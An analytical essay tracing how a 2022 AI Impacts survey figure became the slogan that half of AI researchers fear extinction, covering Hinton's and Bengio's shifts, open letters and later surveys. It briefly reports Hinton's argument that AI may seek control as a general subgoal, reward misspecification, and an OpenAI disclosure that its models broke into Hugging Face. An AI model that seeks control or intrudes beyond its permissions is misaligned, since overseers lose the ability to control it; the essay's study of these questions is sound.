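In spring 2023, many people heard that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim could persuade people who would have dismissed a single expert's estimate, because it seemed to describe a whole profession. The figure matches the 162 answers to one question in a survey that closed in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's release.

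### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies progress in AI, first surveyed the field in 2016 and repeated nearly all of its questions in summer 2022. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, and her colleagues started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. They randomly set some of these researchers aside for another team's survey and emailed everyone else whose address they could find. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that they contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

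In its questionnaire, AI Impacts promised to keep answers anonymous and asked for people's "current best guesses". Three questions were about extinction or something close to it, and none specified a time frame.

| Question | What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The long-run impact of machines that outperform people at every task being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such machines exist | 559 | 5% |
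| Extinction | Progress in AI leading to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 149 | 5% |
| Control | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing that same extinction or disempowerment | 162 | 10% |

The outcomes question dated from 2016. Grace (2022) explained in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the phrase "extremely bad" had come to seem ambiguous, so she added the extinction and control questions and gave them to different random subsets of respondents.

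The results look inconsistent. Losing control of AI is just one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested that the two subsets might have differed by chance. It also mentioned the representativeness heuristic, judging a story likely because it matches one's mental picture, which can make a detailed story seem more probable than a vague one.

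Grace added that the median was very close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, so few answers fall between the two. On the outcomes question, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave 0%. If about a dozen more had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. Almost the same set of answers can therefore be reported as half of respondents giving at least 10% or as a median of 5%.

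### From the survey to the slogan

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the harms of technology, did a great deal to spread the claim, which they used in a talk called "The AI Dilemma". The center showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and listed the claim among the talk's main takeaways. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, the speaker calls it "a stat that took me by surprise", repeats it, and asks the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half its engineers say there is a 10% chance that everybody goes down.

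The plane also opens the New York Times essay that the two men wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harris shared a video of the talk on 13 April, about three weeks after the essay appeared. On 25 April, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also used the statistic in his Time article *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023).

| Version | Whose opinion | What they feared | What had gone |
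|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI Dilemma" | "AI researchers" | Extinction from our inability to control AI | Disempowerment, the number of answers, the response rate |
| New York Times, 24 March 2023 | "Over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or disempowerment from future AI systems | The reference to control, the small subset, the response rate |
| Time, 25 April 2023 | "AI researchers" | Extinction caused by AI | Disempowerment, control, the number of answers, the response rate |

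None of these versions included the 5% medians.

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, mentioned disempowerment in brackets and linked to the survey, so a careful reader could have checked the claim. But they described the respondents as the people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", when AI Impacts had recruited them for publishing conference papers and many may never have worked for such a company. They also left out the reference to control, which made the control question very similar to the extinction question, for which the correct median was 5%. Their figure may instead have been the 48% from the outcomes question, rounded up.

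The NBC presenter Lester Holt gave a more accurate version in a television interview with Harris and Raskin. He said that "nearly half" of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome like human extinction, which fits the outcomes question well. Raskin then used the analogy of the plane and its engineers and put the figure back at 50%, according to *Video Link*, a post on the EA Forum. On Twitter, Harris wrote that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES", beside a picture of a crashed plane. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted the tweet in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

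Other writers then took the figure from these versions. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) took both the number and the plane analogy from the New York Times essay, and Futurism repeated Tegmark's sentence. By 9 May, according to Mathias Sundin of the website Warp News, people were repeating the claim as fact at conferences and on podcasts.

In a passage quoted under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum writer was puzzled that machine-learning researchers' public behaviour seemed "wildly out of step" with half of them seeing a 10% chance that their work would end in catastrophe. A commenter doubted that the survey supported this inference. The researchers might have been hiding their fear, but a best guess in a 15-minute questionnaire is also a much weaker commitment than a belief someone acts on.

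### What the critics counted

Weiss-Blatt downloaded the survey's anonymised data and found the 149 and 162 answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check pointing out that only 81 people had put the risk at 10% or higher. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt demanded that the New York Times and Time issue corrections, arguing that 81 people, some of them students, could hardly represent a field of hundreds of thousands. She also objected to AI Impacts' funders and to the lack of peer review, though a journal had published the nearly identical survey of 2016.

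In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin (2023) calculated a 4% response rate for the question by dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted.

The count of 81 is right, but the 4% is not a response rate. A response rate is the share of people asked who answer, and AI Impacts never put the control question to most of its respondents. If a pollster gives each of 1,000 people one of four questions at random and everybody answers, each question gets about 250 answers, and its response rate is 100%, not 25%.

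Grace makes the same point in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025. It mostly discusses her 2023 survey, which used very similar methods. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in that survey answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped one.

Asking a random subset gives a less precise estimate than asking the full group, but doesn't skew it in either direction. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so if all 738 respondents had received the control question, between 42% and 58% of them would probably have said 10% or more. The small number of answers makes the "half" less certain and may help explain why the control and extinction medians differed, but it doesn't make the result meaningless.

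Sundin had a better case against the way Harris, Tegmark and others chose their number. They picked the question with the highest median and ignored the hopeful answers. On the outcomes question, 110 people (20%) gave an extremely good outcome a probability of at least 50%, while only 50 people (9%) gave an extremely bad outcome a probability that high. Someone warning of a danger has no duty to list the benefits, and a 10% chance of extinction would be alarming even if the other 90% looked very good. Leaving out the median of 5% on a nearly identical question is harder to excuse.

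He also objected to the plane comparison. Nobody knows how to build superintelligence, he argued, so asking researchers about its dangers is like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. The plane comparison is also misleading about time. A passenger's risk lasts a few hours, but respondents to the control question could have been thinking of the next ten years or the next three hundred.

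### The people who didn't reply

The 17% response rate is a more serious weakness, because nobody knows what the other 83% would have said. Among everyone AI Impacts contacted, the share who would put the risk at 10% or more could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to about 91%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but even a moderate difference between respondents and nonrespondents would distort the result. For example, if a field had 100 worried researchers and 200 unworried ones, and 20% of the worried and 10% of the unworried replied, the survey would get 20 answers from each group. Worried researchers would then be half of the respondents but only a third of the field.

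In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to think this kind of bias was small. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them were unworried, counting them would lower a share of 50% to about 43%. Of those who did start, 95% finished.

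Some people might still have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of the University of Oxford and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in how many people replied. She says this was not a careful experiment. She also found that people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, but those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Their underrepresentation would have lowered the estimates.

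Her most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of fear of extinction, so it is hard to argue that worried activists produced the 5% result. But this also makes the result less valuable as expert judgement. Someone who has discussed a subject a few times at most has little evidence about it, and may have answered 5% because they didn't know or because they were repeating something a colleague said.

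Some researchers did skip the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many took an "AI-doomer" point of view, and that some required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey but regretted it because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually reply to emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

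Grace acknowledges that she knows of a few people like Dietterich. Her arguments make a huge bias unlikely, but they mostly concern 2023. She uses them to defend the claim that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something comparably bad, which is more modest than the slogan. She accepts that nobody can tell how much of that 5% is literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, and she warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

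The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction oversimplifies a summer 2022 survey of published machine-learning researchers. Half of a random subset of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that humans would fail to control AI and so die out or permanently lose power. A similar group answering a broader question typically said 5%.

### One survey, many reports

By 26 May 2023, four days before the extinction statement, AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations of its survey. Five were in the New York Times, and others were in Bloomberg, Vox, Politico and the Economist. The list includes both Harari's essay and Ezra Klein's column "This Changes Everything", so their reports that many AI experts were worried came from the same survey. A reader who saw the statistic in both and then again in Time, and raised their p(doom) each time, was counting one survey three times.

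The statistic also could not show that GPT-4 had alarmed researchers, since they answered the survey before GPT-4 or ChatGPT came out. It became famous in spring 2023 because people were suddenly interested in AI and some of them had large audiences, as the cascade account would predict. But many researchers had already put a substantial probability on catastrophe in an anonymous survey months before the public warnings began, so at least some of those who spoke up in 2023 may have been disclosing an old worry rather than reacting to a cascade.

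The correction also spread through personal recommendations. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended Sundin's article as "worth reading" the day after it appeared, according to Upcarta's listing of the article (2023). Anyone who followed his advice learned that the slogan was unreliable, but also read the mistaken response rate of 4%.

Semafor shortened the result of AI Impacts' next survey in the same way. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more for extinction or severe disempowerment, and the January 2024 headline was *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*.

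## Resignations, signatures and the influence of prominent scientists

AI Impacts kept its survey answers anonymous, so the public saw only the percentage of researchers who were worried. Hinton and Bengio spoke under their own names, and people listened largely because of who they were. A famous scientist's warning can lead others to issue their own for quite different reasons.

Some people treat Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI as evidence. A programmer who knows little about how neural networks learn may reasonably think extinction more likely after hearing that Hinton fears it. Others treat the warning as permission to voice their own fears, because colleagues can't easily dismiss a fear as science fiction once Hinton shares it. The warning can also put pressure on researchers who aren't worried but don't want to look complacent beside him.

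All of these people may end up on the same list, but only the programmer has changed their mind. Their histories should differ. People who took the warning as information should be able to say who convinced them. Those who were waiting for permission should have shown signs of worry earlier, and those who gave in to pressure should privately disagree with what they signed.

### Hinton's reasons

Hinton was late to fear AI. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that its world-destroying computer was a neural network, because the film made the technology look promising (Rothman, 2023, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*). He thought his research might come to fruition a century later. Neowin quoted him as saying that "a few people believed" AI could become smarter than people, while he and most others thought this was far off. He therefore knew that some people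 disagreed with him, but their opinion had not changed his mind.

By his own account, Hinton changed his mind after comparing language models with the brain. In an MIT Technology Review interview excerpted in *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review* (2023), he said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that the machine might have a better way of learning. Digital networks can also share knowledge almost instantly. If 10,000 copies each learn something different, every copy can know what the others learned, while people have to explain things to one another.

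Geoffrey Hinton had long assumed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. "A few months ago, I suddenly changed my mind," he said in a talk reported by the New Statesman. He had spent his last years at Google looking for learning methods suited to brain-like hardware, but could not get them to work as well as backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. In cascade models, his failed experiments would count as a private signal, and few of the people who later signed statements had a comparable one.

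Rothman reports that ChatGPT astonished Hinton, and that he grew more uneasy the more he used it. Hinton had replied to an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked the program to explain the joke. It said the phrase implied that Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it said the phrase also implied that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

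Hinton's case that a more intelligent machine would be dangerous relied on an argument that AI safety researchers had made for years: "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control." A machine might therefore try to gain control while pursuing almost any task, and he said nobody knew how to prevent it. The new evidence does not itself show this danger, and mainly changed his view of how soon the argument would matter.

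Hinton also mentioned his temperament. He told MIT Technology Review that when people estimate the risk of something bad, an optimist may say 5% and a pessimist may call it certain, while a mildly depressed person will say about 40% and usually be right. "I'm mildly depressed, which is why I'm scared," he said. If he meant it seriously, part of the difference between him and his more cheerful colleagues came from temperament rather than evidence or social influence.

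### Leaving Google

Hinton had signed neither of the two open letters on AI that came out that spring. *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. Hinton replied on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google. He told MIT Technology Review that he could not discuss AI safety freely "as long as I'm paid by Google", and that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering a lot of details.

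In March 2023, while Hinton still worked at Google, CBS asked him about AI wiping out humanity, and he said only that it was "not inconceivable". Two days after the news of his departure, he told a conference, "I'm sounding the alarm", and MIT Sloan reported that he now saw AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat". OpenAI released no stronger model in the five weeks between the two appearances, so leaving Google probably explains some of the change in tone. Hinton had been holding back, but for a few months at most, because his fear was that recent.

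A resignation makes a warning more credible if the speaker gives up something valuable. Hinton was 75 and already wanted to stop technical work when he left Google, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. But after leaving, he no longer had a reason to protect the company. He noted that his praise of Google would be more credible once he had left, and the same was true of his warnings about its technology.

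### Bengio's account

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explains that before 2023 he had read the main arguments for worrying about AI. He had reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which his prominent colleague Stuart Russell argued that people might lose control of superhuman AI. Russell's detailed warning made him more aware of the danger, and he understood the argument intellectually, but he continued his research as before. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before then.

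When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed progress at slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2". Bengio had spent more than two years on a new training method that he hoped would supply the reasoning ability such models still lacked, so he had his own grounds for thinking that the gap might soon close. He shortened his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

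He signed the pause letter during this period. He had realised that a cheap adjustment could turn a harmless model into a tool for someone malicious, and that people could easily turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio credits Hinton with one argument, from a talk in Cambridge in May 2023, that a machine that matched human intelligence would automatically exceed it because computers can exchange knowledge many orders of magnitude faster than people can by talking. But Bengio had already signed the pause letter in March. In a statement on 5 April, quoted in Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, he said, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago," and gave the "unexpected acceleration" of AI as his reason. Hinton's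 resignation came a month later, so it cannot have caused this public warning.

The press sometimes reversed the order of events. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* said that Bengio had "followed" Hinton in publicly voicing his anxiety and had told the BBC that he felt "lost". Bengio denies using that word with the BBC or anyone else. A reader who relied on this article would have seen what looked like a cascade, with one founder of the field after another becoming alarmed.

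### Sorting the reasons

| | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities seen | GPT-4's knowledge, ChatGPT's explanation of a joke, the failure of his brain-like methods | ChatGPT's command of language, GPT-4's reasoning, progress in his own research |
| Arguments considered | Digital copies share knowledge, and control helps with almost any goal | Models are cheap to misuse, and nobody knows how to control an AI agent |
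| People listened to | Credited no colleague with the main change | Russell's book, Hinton's talk and "many arguments from different people" |

The quotation in the last row comes from Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he says he wrote down the arguments partly for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

Both accounts fit the evidence-driven explanation fairly well. Both men began to expect advanced AI sooner when they became more worried, as we would expect if the new models had caused their worry. They also had evidence from their own laboratories. Bengio relied more on other people, but mostly on arguments he could check himself.

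These are still the men's own explanations, and scientists have good reason to cite evidence. Few would tell a reporter that their friends' fears had influenced them. People also reconstruct their past reactions. In the essay, Bengio's immediate response to ChatGPT was to look for its failures, while Time described his reaction on encountering it as "visceral". Both could be true of different days, but they suggest different accounts of how quickly the program alarmed him. His remark of 5 April is better evidence than either, because he made it within days of the pause letter's release and before Hinton's departure could have influenced his memory.

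Bengio warns that biases may affect his own thinking too. He also describes a motive for denying the danger, because accepting it meant asking whether his life's work had been harmful. People deserve more trust when they reach a conclusion that hurts their pride, but by then Bengio's warnings had also brought him an invitation to testify to the US Senate.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had once been Hinton's student. He too told MIT Technology Review that machines would become smarter than people in every domain. But he "completely" disagreed that they would dominate people for that reason, arguing that the smartest humans are not the most dominating. LeCun had access to much the same evidence as Hinton but was not afraid. Scientists could change their forecasts of when machines would overtake people because of the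 new models and still disagree about what would happen next.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Thousands of less famous people also signed the pause letter, and Struckman and Kupiec asked some of them why. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. Of these 143 people, 37 contributed, including 21 who gave interviews.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. A large majority did not accept the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. But they all believed that companies were developing AI too fast. Vardi worried about fraudulent emails, Phillip Isola of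 MIT about weapons, and Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand about criminals who clone voices to demand ransoms. James Koppel, a software specialist, was unusual in worrying most about threats to humanity's existence.

Many signatories wanted to attract attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act, because "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. That cover is a form of permission, but for companies rather than frightened researchers.

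Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He told the students that it could have public impact "given the main signatories". The famous names had not convinced him of the letter's argument, but they made his own signature more likely to be noticed. Endorsements can therefore also attract others through publicity. This makes a list of signatories harder to interpret, because more famous first signatories give others more reason to sign a text they don't believe.

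The quoted signatories said they disliked some sentences in the text but signed because they wanted a public debate. None of them said that anyone had pushed them to sign, though this disagreement might suggest pressure.

In their course paper, Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias" and a very small sample. Three quarters of the people they contacted did not take part. Signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who agreed with every word, which would make disagreement look more common than it was. The interviews also came after weeks of public criticism of the letter, and participants approved how the students presented them, so some may have distanced themselves from the letter's most alarming passages. The students give no count for the "large majority". They also chose early signatories, most of whom had signed before the list was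 public, so the study provides little evidence about the many thousands who signed later, when they could see the famous names.

The study is still strong evidence that signing the pause letter did not necessarily mean fearing extinction. Will Knight of Wired, quoted by MIT News, wrote that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity." Other observers had inferred more from the list, including Matuschak, who cites the letter's signatories first in support of his claim that "AI risk is not a niche fear". The interviews support that claim if it covers the "various kinds" of risk mentioned in his title.

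### One sentence, many opinions

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) avoided some of these difficulties by asking for much less in its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* noted that few people from the leading AI labs had signed the pause letter. This is unsurprising, since the letter called for a halt to their employers' most important work. An employee could sign the CAIS statement without calling for any change at work.

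CAIS had also left specific dangers and remedies out of its statement. More people will sign a statement without such details, but their signatures are then weaker evidence of what each of them thinks.

Suppose an organiser approaches 1,000 researchers. Their p(doom) is 0.1% for 200 of them, 2% for 500, 10% for 200 and 50% for the last 100. Anyone above 1% thinks the danger should be a global priority, so the one-sentence statement gets 800 signatures. A statement that humanity has no better than an even chance of survival would get only 100 signatures from the same people.

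The average p(doom) of the 800 signatories is 10%, but the typical signatory's is 2%, because the most worried people pull up the average. If a frightening new model then led everyone at 2% to raise their estimate to 4%, there would still be 800 signatures. Concern can therefore double among most signatories without changing the count. The count can also jump from 100 to 800 because someone rewrote the text.

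The Center for AI Safety presented the list of signatories as evidence, saying in its press release that the coalition was "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. The release contained no new research. It said the signatories included three Turing Award winners, the two most cited computer scientists and people who had written standard AI textbooks. For a reader without technical knowledge, these credentials were the main reason to believe the statement.

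Some of the signatories had little expertise in AI. CAIS labels more than 20 of the first 50 names on its page "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists". This group includes people who run AI companies, but also the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. McKibben and Tribe may have studied the question closely, but they probably relied more on experts' judgement than Hinton or Bengio did, so their signatures add less independent evidence.

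### Followers and early worriers

Some of the 2023 signatories had clearly held the view before. Russell had published his book in 2019. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it), signed both texts. He told Struckman and Kupiec about a problem he had already discussed in his textbook, that a machine may achieve the goal it was given in a way its designers never wanted. For Barto and Russell, the statements were an occasion to repeat a concern they had already expressed in print.

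Evidence that signatories copied one another is mostly indirect. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed its one-sentence statement to a few prominent experts and later put Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list of signatories, so many people must have seen those names before signing. The names could have influenced them, but this doesn't show how many people they influenced.

Direct evidence of pressure is even scarcer, partly because people rarely admit to giving in to it. Warning about AI had become common by early May. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023) called it "a popular pastime" among figures as varied as Elon Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky. But LeCun continued to dissent in public, and no leader of Meta signed the extinction statement, so prominent people could still refuse.

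Some people apparently still felt pressure to stay silent years later. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes asking public figures to endorse a book he had written with Yudkowsky. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, although some of the officials praised it in private. Five of the seven national security professionals he approached endorsed it strongly. The book argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so a person could fear extinction and still find the book too extreme to endorse. But the officials who praised it only in private were hiding at least part of their opinion, and Hinton's and Bengio's warnings had not made them feel free to state it publicly.

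### The employees' letter of July 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

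| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | July 2026 |
| Request | Stop training the strongest models for six months | Make extinction risk a global priority | Prepare tools for a possible slowdown |
| Mentions extinction | No | Yes | No |
| Signatures | 27,565 by early May | More than 350 at launch | 1,224 by the following day |

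The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the letter's wording for letting people sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he saw a "deadly race" in which survival depended on slowing down together. His colleague Dean Ball, who had given a p(doom) of less than 0.1% on *Doom Debates*, signed even though he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had declined to give a p(doom), signed to make sure the option to slow down existed.

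Soares thought the organisers had sacrificed too much clarity for this breadth. He complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean recent security failures, when some signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought this was the right choice, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatories.

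The letter also provides a rough test of workplace pressure to sign. Anthropic endorsed it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. By the evening of 28 July, 546 Anthropic employees had signed, or 9.8% of the workforce as estimated from LinkedIn, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. If employees had felt strong pressure to copy Amodei, we would expect more than a tenth to sign. However, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and many others may not have heard of the letter by then. Anthropic's higher share could reflect its employees' opinions, its executives' approval or better organisation.

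OpenAI had disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face the week before. One OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, said that "recent events" showed that alignment needed more work. Others mentioned the speed of progress or competition between companies. The organisers must have collected many names before publication, and some people may have signed before they knew of the break-in. It is impossible to tell how many without dated signatures, as with the pause letter and GPT-4.

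The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo changed his published probabilities largely in response to the letter. Learning that more than a thousand insiders would support preparations for a slowdown made him more optimistic that humanity would choose wisely. Mowshowitz also said the letter had noticeably increased his hope of survival. Because signatures show both how many people are worried and how many are willing to act, they can either raise or lower a reader's p(doom).

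## What researchers said in anonymous surveys and structured debates

Anonymous surveys remove most of the social pressure that comes with signing an open letter. AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in summer 2022, before ChatGPT, and in October 2023, after both open letters and Hinton's departure from Google. If the events in between had made the typical researcher privately more afraid of extinction, the 2023 estimates of its probability should have been higher.

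### Before and after spring 2023

For the second survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported 2,778 replies in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Two of the questions about extinction were the same as in the 2022 survey.

| What might cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Width of the middle half |
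|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 points | 5% | 19 points |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 points | 10% | 29 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 29 points |

The mean for the general question rose by half a percentage point. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's mean is likely to be from that of the whole group, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. It is 1.81 points for 2022 and 0.63 for 2023. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 1.81² + 0.63², or 1.92 points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from −3.3 to +4.3 points. Allowing for chance, the true change could therefore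 have been anything from a modest fall to a rise of about a quarter, and a doubling is very unlikely.

The mean for the control question fell by 1.1 points, with an interval from −5.6 to +3.4. Because different people answered the two questions, the two changes can be combined into a more precise estimate. Weighted by precision, they average to a fall of 0.2 points, with an interval from −3.0 to +2.7. If the two surveys reached comparable people, their average p(doom) probably rose by less than three points during the year the term became famous.

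Answers to the broader question about the long-run impact of machines that outperform people at every task became less alarming between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability given to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave them at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The question received 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large. Respondents also gave less probability to extremely good outcomes, so they had not simply become more optimistic.

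When a median falls on a round number, it can double because a few people answer differently, as the 2022 results showed, but it can also stay the same when many people change their minds. Suppose 101 researchers answer, and 45 say less than 5%, 20 say exactly 5%, and 36 say 10% or more. The median is the 51st-lowest answer, which is 5%. If 14 of the 20 then doubled their estimate to 10%, the median would still be 5%.

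The mean might not show the same change, because those 14 people would raise it by only 0.7 points, too little for surveys of this size to detect. The share of people at or above 10% would be a better measure. On the control question, that share hardly changed, from 50% (81 of 162) in 2022 to 51.4% in 2023.

The middle half of the answers to each question also covered as wide a range in 2023 as in 2022. That range should have narrowed if many respondents had moved towards the estimates of a few famous colleagues.

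### Sooner, but not deadlier

The same researchers had come to expect advanced AI sooner. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, that date moved to 2047, after shifting by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for the full automation of all occupations moved even further, from 2164 to 2116, although it is unclear why this would come so long after machines can do every task.

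These dates depend heavily on how AI Impacts asked for them. People who gave a probability for a fixed year expected the machines in 34 years, while those who gave a year for a fixed probability expected them in 17. But the form of the question can't explain the whole change, because even 34 years is less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average date moved by one year.

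Respondents evidently learned something between the surveys, most likely from the new models. One reason their estimates of extinction risk stayed the same may be that the repeated questions had no deadline. Someone who is sure that such machines will come eventually, and gives them a 5% chance of causing extinction, will answer 5% whether they expect the machines in 2060 or 2047.

Survey respondents' opinions about what would happen after machines outperformed people at everything changed little. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate explosively within two years of that point. Hinton and Bengio became more afraid when they began to expect advanced AI sooner. The typical respondent also began to expect it sooner but did not give a higher probability of catastrophe.

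This is evidence against a sudden rise in private fear among published researchers, whether caused by GPT-4 or by their colleagues' warnings. It fits better with explanations in which public statements changed but private beliefs did not, such as reputational pressure, researchers voicing worries they already had, and selection effects. In October 2023, 55% of the 671 people who answered another question attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. If alarm had become the accepted opinion in the profession, we would expect fewer people to say this, even anonymously.

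The surveys are much weaker evidence about the people who spoke out. If all 350 initial signatories of the extinction statement had doubled their estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, a survey of thousands of other researchers could easily have missed it. AI Impacts also did not survey the same individuals each year, so some researchers could have become more worried and others less, with little change in the overall results.

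AI Impacts also recruited more widely in 2023, adding four venues to the two conferences it had surveyed in 2022 and offering $50 for taking part. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the other respondents, so the wider recruitment probably didn't hide a large rise. Response rates were similar, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

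### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the general extinction question. The mean had risen by about two points in a year and the median had doubled, though a small shift in answers around a round number could have caused the doubling.

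Press reports differ on how many people gave these answers. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives 1,489. Portfolio reports 1,489 as the total for three versions of the question, with a combined mean of 18.2%. Portfolio is probably right, because in 2023 AI Impacts gave each person only one of three versions, the third of which asked about the next 100 years.

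The combined mean for the three versions in 2023 was about 16.6%. If AI Impacts used the versions in the same proportions in 2024, and the answers varied about as much, the increase was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 3.1. This is barely large enough to suggest that chance doesn't fully explain the increase.

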